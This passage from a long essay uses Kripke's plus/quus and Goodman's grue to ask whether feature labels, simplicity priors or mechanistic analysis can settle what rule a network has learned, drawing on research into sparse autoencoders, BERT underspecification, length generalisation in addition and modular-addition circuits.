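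Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia model, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. These features had lower label scores on average, but some scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. A researcher who had seen only an autoencoder without this feature would have had no reason to think the network represented it.

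Here the data don't settle which features are on the list, even before anyone tries to label them. If someone trained one autoencoder, found good labels for its features, and concluded that these are the concepts the network uses, the same reasoning with another seed would have given them a partly different list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

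The 30% figure doesn't hold for all autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

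The features that kept reappearing also contributed more to reconstructing GPT-2's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of these stable features from an autoencoder increased its reconstruction error more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

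Even the unstable features were not just noise, because although individual directions rarely recurred, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps of a city can show the same streets but use grids at different angles, so that none of their squares match. If the autoencoders differ in this way, there may be no single correct set of features for this region, just as there is no single correct grid for the city.

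Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a network builds its activations from a definite set of basic features, and that an autoencoder of limited size finds the most common ones. If so, a larger autoencoder should find the same features as a smaller one, plus others. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 features. When they trained autoencoders on five different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method.

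These percentages don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and different ways of matching features. They all fit the view that a core of features recurs and the rest depend on details of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two autoencoders can function similarly without having the same features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data, so that they knew the true features. They made up 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and mixed them into lists of 100 numbers. Four designs of autoencoder rebuilt the data about equally well, each accounting for about 71% of its variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

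A feature that recurs in every run is less likely to be an accident of the random seed, but its label may be wrong in the same way every time. If the penalty on active features makes one autoencoder leave algebra out of its "mathematics" feature, the penalty may well do the same to the next autoencoder.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Whole networks can also match on familiar cases and differ elsewhere. In a classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with one copy of BERT and trained it further 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the last part of the network. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

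McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." The models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

A model that guessed at random would get about half of these questions right, so one that scores 0% must be giving the same wrong answer every time, namely that the second sentence follows from the first. This fits a rival rule of saying yes whenever the two sentences contain the same words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models that failed as using roughly this strategy, and the more successful ones as using grammar. It also cites later work that found the two groups in separate regions of the space of possible weights. These models are therefore close to a natural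 example of quus, in which two rules agree on most of the usual questions and a new kind of question separates them.

The parallel is inexact because models with equal accuracy can give different answers. Two models that each get 84% right could disagree on as many as 32% of the questions, if they never got the same question wrong. Comparing the 100 models question by question might therefore have revealed the two strategies without any new sentences. Jones's past sums can't reveal a difference in this way, because plus and quus give the same answer to every one of them.

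Some differences between runs also come from chance in the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs of the standard-sized BERT on a different task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions, so most of the apparent difference between runs was luck. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was real. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a range as wide as 0% to 66%.

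D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in use. They found examples in several fields, including medical imaging and genomics.

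Newer models can score about the same on one test but differ on another. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave ten language models 214 school-level word problems. Two of them, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved 91.6% and 90.2%. The researchers then had each model write a general formula for a similar problem and apply its own formula to the new numbers. Qwen3-32B got 86.9% right on this task, and Qwen3-8B got 72.0%. These two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is less controlled than McCoy's, but it also shows the risk of relying on one test.

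### Sums with more digits

Barman and colleagues also tested language models on Kripke's own example, addition. They trained the models on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a set length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The plain version of Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of sums right within that range and none when the numbers were one or two digits longer.

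They also gave models extra help. One scheme marked the position of each digit, so the model could tell which digits belonged in the same column. Another added information about each number's value to the model's input, and during training rewarded the model for keeping track of things such as columns and carrying. Neither gave the model a procedure for addition. The table shows the percentage of sums some of the models got right.

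| Model and method | Most digits in training | Within range | 1–2 digits more | 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, positions marked | 20 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number information added | 20 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, number information added | 30 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

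Someone who meant quus would answer 5 to every long sum, as reliably as other people add. They would not collapse as the plain Qwen model did, although Barman and colleagues say that the puzzle about plus and quus predicts this collapse. The model's score of 0% shows only that its answers were wrong. They might follow a rule, such as always dropping the first digit, or they might have no pattern that anyone could describe. With the swapped sentences, a score of 0% revealed what the BERT models were doing because there was only one wrong answer to give. A sum of two 21-digit numbers has an enormous number of wrong answers, and the score does not distinguish between them.

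A wrong answer to a long sum also doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn addition. People who can add make more mistakes with longer numbers too. Barman and colleagues recognise this, and say that a system that has learned the rule should either keep succeeding or get worse gradually because of limits such as memory. The plain Qwen model did neither. If it had made errors at a steady rate per digit, and still got 76% right within range, it should have got more than half of the sums with 21 or 22 digits right.

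In another experiment the decline was more gradual. Barman and colleagues gave larger models a written procedure for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. If the model slipped at a steady rate, its accuracy would fall to about 48%, because the longer sums have seven times as many steps and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. So most of its decline could come from such slips. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, but the same calculation gives about 25%, so its failure needs further explanation.

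Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but it recorded the procedure correctly for only 24 of them. For the other 66, its written steps contained mistakes. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that it followed the instructions all 90 times. It may have added the numbers in some other way and written out the steps badly, but we can't tell what it did from the record alone.

These results are also a poor guide to the limits of current AI. The models range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and the ones in the table are at the lower end. The strongest commercial models are more capable, and a model that can run a calculator does not need to do the addition itself. Barman and colleagues accept that tools, or better ways of marking positions, might extend the range further. They also point out that longer numbers test two abilities, since a model has to represent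 a number before it can add it. A model might have a sound method for adding columns and still fail because it mixes up the columns. Position marks helped the plain Qwen model, which suggests that this was at least part of its problem.

The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B that received help come closest to the philosophers' problem. Both learned from sums of up to 20 digits, and they scored almost the same with 21 or 22 digits, at 72.9% and 73.4%. With 23 or 24 digits, the version with added number information got 10.4% right and the one with marked positions got 34.2%. Someone who stopped testing at 22 digits might have concluded that both had learned to add equally well, or even preferred the version with added number information, which had done better on sums of up to 20 digits. Both trained on the same kind of sums, so the difference came from the help each received.

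## Does a preference for simplicity decide between the candidates?

Hardly anyone who sees a page of correct sums thinks of quus, and the obvious reason is that quus, like grue, contains a pointless exception. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, would give the gemologist a reason to assign grue a low prior, and a researcher a reason to try the label "dogs" before "dogs except Labradors born after next Tuesday". But applying it first requires a way to measure simplicity.

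### Simplicity in bits

The usual proposal is to count symbols. Choose a language that states hypotheses as strings of bits (zeros and ones). The description length L(h) of a hypothesis h is the number of bits in the shortest string that states it, and its prior is

P(h) = 2^(−L(h))

Coin tosses explain the formula. Someone who writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails has one chance in 2^20 of producing a particular 20-bit string, and each further bit halves the chance. (The code must be one in which no complete string is the beginning of another, which keeps the priors from adding up to more than 1.)

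In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov used computer programs as the descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a universal machine, which can run any program. Hutter (2009) points out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that a string of a million ones has a short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. Solomonoff's prior for some data adds up 2^(−length) over all the programs whose output begins with those data. Every hypothesis that fits the data therefore contributes, but the short ones dominate.

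Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits in a language with basic words for green and blue, and that the date clause needed to define grue adds 10 more. The green hypothesis then has a prior of 2^−20 and the grue hypothesis has a prior of 2^−30, which is 1,024 times smaller. In a language with basic words for grue and bleen, green needs the date clause instead, so the odds reverse.

| | Basic words "green" and "blue" | Basic words "grue" and "bleen" |
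|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| Prior odds, green to grue | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

Even in the first language, the odds of 1,024 to 1 favour green over only a single version of grue. If seven of the ten extra bits specify the date, there are 128 possible dates, each giving a different version of grue. The priors of these versions add up to an eighth of green's, so the odds for green against all of them together are only 8 to 1.

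### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity has a partial defence against the charge that it depends on the choice of language. For any two universal programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every string x

The proof uses an interpreter, a P program that carries out instructions written in Q. A Q program will run in P with this interpreter in front of it, so the shortest P program for x is no longer than the shortest Q program plus the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a version for complexity given some side information, where the constant also depends only on the two languages. If each interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the complexity of a string measured at about a million bits differs between the two languages by at most about 0.1 percent.

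However, a small constant difference in length makes a large difference to a prior, because each extra bit halves it. The two languages in the table differ by only 10 bits in the length they give each hypothesis, but the odds between the hypotheses differ by a factor of 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million.

Evidence can usually overcome a disagreement of that size. Consider the hypothesis that each emerald has an independent 50% chance of being green. Each green emerald observed doubles the odds favoring "all emeralds are green" over this hypothesis, so twenty of them make up for a factor of a million. But green and grue fit the observations in the gemologist's notebook equally well, so those observations don't reduce the disagreement here. The theorem shows that the constant is finite, but this helps only when data can distinguish the hypotheses.

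The constant also has no upper limit, since a language can have a one-bit word for any hypothesis its designer likes. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls the dependence on a language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, because someone could choose the language to suit any measure of simplicity on finite data. Scorzato's "Ξ = 0" raises the same problem for scientific theories.

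Hutter, one of the theory's leading advocates, thinks it has good answers to the classic puzzles about induction. Yet he lists grue among the open problems and describes how new predicates make the grue hypothesis the simpler one. He also wants a way to identify "natural" universal machines, which would remove the arbitrary constants. He considers this the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise says that subjectivity remains in the choice of description language, and presents Kolmogorov's use of Turing machines as an attempt to deal with it.

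Musat mentions a recent suggestion from Ebtekar and colleagues to measure the length of programs that have access to all the information that already exists. This would make the language a matter of fact. With a library of human writing to draw on, a program could refer to green with less code than it would need for grue. But that advantage comes from what people have written, so it looks a lot like Goodman's entrenchment measured in bits, and the same objection applies.

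### A limit on total error

Solomonoff's method does come with a strong guarantee, though it concerns the total amount of error and not any particular prediction. Take an endless sequence of colours that some program of K bits would print. At each step n, the method gives some probability p_n to the colour that actually comes next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives at least the prior weight of the program that prints the sequence, which is 2^−K. Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, it follows that

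(1 − p_1) + (1 − p_2) + (1 − p_3) + … ≤ K × ln 2 ≈ 0.69K

The left side adds up the probability the method assigns to wrong answers over the entire future. If the sequence has a 20-bit program, the total is at most 13.9. In a language where the same sequence takes 30 bits, it is at most 20.8. A bad choice of basic words therefore weakens the guarantee by only about seven mistakes, however many emeralds there are. Hutter explains that Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences with some randomness, provided a computer could calculate the probabilities.

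The guarantee is strong for how little it assumes, but it doesn't specify when errors will occur. Someone who uses the grue language, and gives green odds of 1 to 1,024, will be almost completely wrong about the first emerald after t. That error adds about one unit to a total that the bound allows to reach 20.8, so it doesn't violate the bound. The bound also holds in a world where emeralds are grue, since a short program prints that sequence too.

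Hutter also shows that at step n, the probability the method assigns to a wrong prediction is at least roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n. The method therefore predicts relatively badly at steps that are easy to describe, such as the start of the year 2100, which is why that date is a good choice for t.

### Against the grain of the world

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the grue language to a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would define multiplication once in terms of F, then forget about F. In Aaronson's view, words like "grue" go "against the grain of the world", and the reason has more to do with the world than with human concepts, so we shouldn't expect to find the reason by analysing language alone.

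Aaronson adds that grue is a "small-n effect", one that matters less as learning problems get larger. A grue speaker who mentions green things a thousand times needs to define "green" only once. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, which is negligible beside the length of a large theory.

The odds depend on the difference between the two lengths, however long both are. Suppose a complete science takes 1,000,000 bits and its grue-like rival takes 1,000,010. The rival is only a thousandth of one percent longer, but its prior is 1,024 times smaller. Swapping the languages reverses the odds by just as much as it did for emeralds. Aaronson accepts that the choice of words could matter to someone using Occam's razor to predict the colour of emeralds.

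Aaronson also presents a theorem, proved by Leslie Valiant in 1984, that comes close to justifying a form of the razor. A learner has a list of H hypotheses, one of which is true, and sees examples drawn at random. With

m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis on the list which fits them all is right about at least a share 1 − ε of further cases. For a list of 1,024 hypotheses, with ε at 5% and δ at 1%, 231 examples are enough. Because k bits can name only 2^k hypotheses, a learner who considers only short ones has a short list and needs few examples.

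Both green and grue can be on that list, and 231 green emeralds will not rule out either. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that further cases come from the same source as the examples. If every emerald in the sample comes from before t, the guarantee covers only emeralds from before t, and both hypotheses are right about those. Aaronson considers this assumption the theorem's most serious drawback. Under the theorem's version of the razor, a shorter list also needs fewer examples, whatever hypotheses are on it. A list of 1,024 hypotheses that included grue but not green would need the same 231 examples.

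### Kripke on simplicity

All these difficulties concern the evidential question, where there is a fact about the next emerald and people want to predict it. Kripke thought simplicity could not decide between plus and quus for a different reason. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a teaching handout, explains it with Kripke's example of electrons. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they rely on the simplicity of the explanations that electrons make possible. A higher being who could observe electrons directly would not need to rely on simplicity.

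Miller's *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* quotes a passage in which the sceptic claims that even an omniscient being would find no fact about Jones that distinguishes meaning plus from meaning quus. Simplicity can help people guess which of two possible facts obtains when they can't check. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about which of the two Jones means, so simplicity can't help anyone guess it.

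Simplicity would matter more on Hannah Ginsborg's reading, which treats the challenge as one about knowledge. If the sceptic's point is that Jones has no evidence that he meant addition, it seems relevant that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Miller replies that Kripke called the talk of what an omniscient being would know "merely a dramatic device", a colourful way of denying that there is any fact about what Jones meant.

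Someone could answer the sceptic by saying that simplicity is the missing fact. On this view, Jones means addition because addition is the simplest function that fits Jones's use of "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this among the ten candidates that the sceptic rejects. The view has to say in which language addition is simplest, because addition isn't the simplest function for people who grew up with Kowalenko's quus and quinus.

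Letting simplicity decide also makes it too hard to mean something complicated. Suppose a courier firm sets its price in euros by adding the weights of two parcels in kilos, but charges a flat 5 euros if either weighs 57 kilos or more. A clerk who has handled only light parcels could surely mean this rule by "the price", although addition is simpler and fits every price the clerk has quoted. A defender of simplicity might reply that the clerk has also read the firm's price list. But then the words on the list settle what the clerk means, and the sceptic can ask what settles the meaning of those words.

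Simplicity may therefore be a good guide to which other inputs will activate a feature, but it can't by itself make it an error when the feature activates on a porcelain cat.

### What is simple for a network

The objection that simplicity depends on an arbitrary language is weaker for a trained network, because nobody has to choose a language for it. The code its inputs arrive in and the operations its units perform determine which functions it can compute with few units or small weights.

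Suppose a network receives two numbers about a gem. The first is 1 if the gem is green and 0 if it is blue. The second is 0 if someone examined the gem before t and 1 if nobody did. One unit can report whether the gem is green by passing on the first number. A gem is grue when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. No single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can compute this function, called "exclusive or", so the network needs at least one more layer.

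If the first number had instead been 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, one unit could detect grue, and green would need the extra layer. Goodman's symmetry therefore remains, but it now applies to what the input encodes. In a real network, the sensor settles this. A camera records colour, and Scorzato would add that nobody can build one that records grue without new physics.

Training on gems from before t would not change this preference. The usual training method changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second number, which marks the date, is 0 for every training example, so any weights on it that start at zero stay at zero. That number will then have no effect on the network's output after t, and the network will treat green gems alike under the first code and grue gems alike under the second.

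How simple a function is for a network depends on the network's architecture as well as the code. The parity function on seven inputs, for example, answers "yes" when an odd number of them are 1. A short program can compute it by going through the inputs one at a time and switching its answer at every 1. Written as a list of alternatives of the form "this and this and not that, or …", it needs 64 entries, each mentioning all seven inputs. Musat cites a proof by Mingard and colleagues that, in a certain kind of two-layer network, complexity corresponds to the length of such a list. A network that applies the same layer repeatedly can work more like the short program, so parity can be simple for that network but complicated for the two-layer one.

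### Networks with random weights

Researchers can measure a network's preferences before training by giving it random weights and recording which function it computes. Even a single unit is more likely to compute some functions than others. Suppose it has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if their weighted sum is above zero. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 1 in 128 chance that all seven are negative, in which case the unit outputs "no" for every input. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes, the probability of "always no" would be 1 in 2^128.

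Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the experiment with larger networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Each network had seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and wrote out each resulting function as a string of 128 answers. Some functions came up repeatedly, although ten billion draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats if every function had been equally likely. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so the researchers estimated each string's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten it. The most frequent functions were simple.

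A network with this tendency can still represent complicated functions, but a much smaller share of the possible weight settings produces each of them.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues set each function's prior by how often a network with random weights computes it, then combined that prior with how well the function fits the training data. This let them accurately predict which functions ordinary training would produce.

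Mingard and colleagues also explained why the strength of the bias matters. There are roughly 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If the prior probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel. The million or so functions of 20 bits then have about the same total prior probability as the far larger number of functions of 100 bits, and the data can determine which level of complexity is favored. With a weaker bias, complicated functions dominate because there are so many more of them. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias by changing the spread of the networks' initial weights, which moved the networks into a "chaotic" regime where small changes to an input have large effects on the output.

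Suppose such a network trains on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions still fit, but the network's prior can make some answers on the other 64 inputs far more likely than others. This helps if the true function is simple in the sense the prior favors, but otherwise it makes the network less likely to learn that function.

### The bias depends on the design

Teney and colleagues (2024) found that the preference for simple functions comes from particular components and is not a property of networks in general. Their paper, *Neural Redshift*, examined untrained networks with many different designs. One component that produces the preference is the ReLU, a common rule by which a unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on. With other components, they could build networks biased toward functions of almost any chosen level of complexity. Transformers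 are the type of network behind most language models, and their preferences come from the same components.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used a learning procedure to choose the rule that each unit applies to its total. For image tasks, the procedure produced rules very close to the ReLU. For some other tasks, including predictions from tables of data, it produced rules that favoured more complicated functions and performed better. Designers seem to have arrived at a bias that works well for photographs, and its success depends on the nature of photographs as well as on the networks.

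Another comparison used sensitivity, which measures how often changing one input changes the answer. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any one input reverses the answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older design. The difference persisted after training.

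Musat's theorem connects networks to program length more directly. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. As K(f) grows, the smallest total size of the weights that will compute a function f, measured in units of that precision, approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If training found the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, it would therefore favour functions with short programs, approximately as Solomonoff's prior does. Musat does not show that real training finds this balance, and reports preliminary work suggesting that the usual random distributions of weights do not reproduce Solomonoff's prior.

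The theorem also can't decide a case like green and grue, because it holds only in the limit of very complex functions, where the choice of programming language stops mattering. For 1,024 bits, the formula gives 102.4 units of weight. Ten more bits add less than one unit, too little for such a theorem to settle.

### Simple for whom?

A researcher who knew a network's code, architecture and training method well enough could predict how it would extend its examples. The prediction would be about the network's activations and answers. Someone would still have to put it into words to produce a label, and a function with a short description in English need not be simple for the network.

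Parity can be described in a few words, "an odd number of ones", but many networks are strongly biased against it. Conversely, a single unit can compute a weighted vote of a thousand inputs, though there may be no shorter way to state its rule than to list the thousand weights. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether simplicity for a network matches simplicity in symbolic logic. In its logical examples the objects have no built-in relation to one another, whereas a network receives lists of numbers, some of which are closer together than others. A network may easily treat nearby lists alike even when no word covers what they stand for.

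The "trainers" feature in the random networks had a rule that was simple by the network's standard, but the model describing the feature searched for a shared meaning and missed the rule.

Autoencoder training adds another preference for simplicity by penalizing extra active features. This penalty can turn a "mathematics" feature into one for mathematics except algebra. Although the exception makes the feature's English label longer, it lets the autoencoder describe the text with fewer active features.

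## Does reading the mechanism decide between the candidates?

Researchers have every weight in a network, so they can try to work out its mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that turns an input into an output. If they succeed, they don't have to rely on a general preference for simplicity to guess how the network will extend its examples. Finding that it adds, for instance, would give them a reason, beyond its past right answers, to expect right answers to untried sums. The best case so far is a small network that learned modular addition, in which the numbers go round in a circle.

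### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 12, numbers start again from 0 after 11, much as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and they trained the network on 30% of these. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

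Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network stores each angle as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and adds two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

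sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, so the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns and its cosine is 1.

In 10 + 5 modulo 12, for example, a frequency of 1 puts the numbers 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The first identity gives 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.866 and 9 scores −1.

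The wrong answers 2 and 4 score almost as high as 3, the right answer, but a second circle fixes this. With a frequency of 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, so 3 scores 1 again but 2 and 4 score −0.866. The two circles' scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

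Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network. Of the 512 units in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its error measure by 70%.

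### Where an exception would have to be

Suppose a function matches addition modulo 113 for every pair except 68 and 57, for which it gives 5 instead of 12 (68 + 57 = 125, which is 113 + 12). If the training examples don't include this pair, they fit this function as well as they fit addition modulo 113.

The mechanism fits only the candidate that gives 12. The network turns 68 into ten coordinates, two for each circle, and uses the same ten whatever number it adds to 68. It does the same for 57. To answer 5, it would need extra machinery that responded to 68 and 57 together, but not to either of them with another partner, and that raised the score for 5 above the score for 12. This machinery would have to be somewhere in the weights, so researchers could look for it.

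The argument depends on whether this particular network has any parts that would produce the exception. It avoids the main difficulty with simplicity because the number of words or bits needed to state the exception doesn't matter.

Nanda and colleagues had seen separate machinery for individual pairs earlier in training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. The circles then developed alongside the memorized answers until about pass 9,400. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay removed the memorized answers. The researchers could follow this because a few regular waves cannot pick out individual pairs, so memorized answers are spread across all the frequencies. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats memorizing and generalizing as separate families of mechanism, and hypothesizes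 that no others matter much for this task.

A search like this can miss an exception for a single pair. The formula with five circles accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and one pair is less than 0.01% of the 12,769, so an exception could easily be hidden in the other 5%. Ruling it out without running the pair would require showing that everything outside the five circles is too weak to change any answer. In a network this small, it is easier to run all the pairs. The example is still useful because researchers can compare the mechanism's predictions with a complete list of answers, which they could never have for a language model.

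### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that transformers can also do modular addition by a second mechanism. They used the modulus 59 and varied the network's attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. With ordinary attention, the network used the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it treated all tokens alike, the network used the second mechanism, the Pizza.

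The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between the two numbers. In addition modulo 12, the halfway points of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. For example, 1 and 2 add up to 3, and so do 10 and 5. The halfway point for 1 and 2 is near the edge, and the one for 10 and 5 is on the same line, close to the centre on the other side. The network finds the answer by working out which line the point is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, whereas the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

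The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 12, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

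This weakness also helped identify the mechanism. On each circle, the Pizza multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When each circle was isolated in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

A Clock and a Pizza that both answer every pair correctly compute the same function, so no one could tell them apart from a list of answers. Researchers who mistook one for the other would still be right about which function the network computes, but wrong about how it adds. They would also look for errors in the wrong places, because only the Pizza gives a reason to test nearly opposite pairs.

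McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. In the networks, a unit with a given frequency is active on a set of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the sets from different circles overlap at the right answer.

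A network needs few circles because each new one excludes many wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for circles with randomly chosen frequencies. By their formula, six circles are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every rival by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of a million, thirteen are enough.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such a mechanism arises from random weights. They trained networks with 512 units to add modulo 23. At the start, each unit's weights are a mixture of all eleven possible frequencies. During training, one frequency outgrows the others in each unit. It is one that happened to start strong and whose waves in the unit's input and output weights were already well aligned. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery. A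 single unit gives a noisy signal, but the units that share a frequency have their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs.

### How language models add

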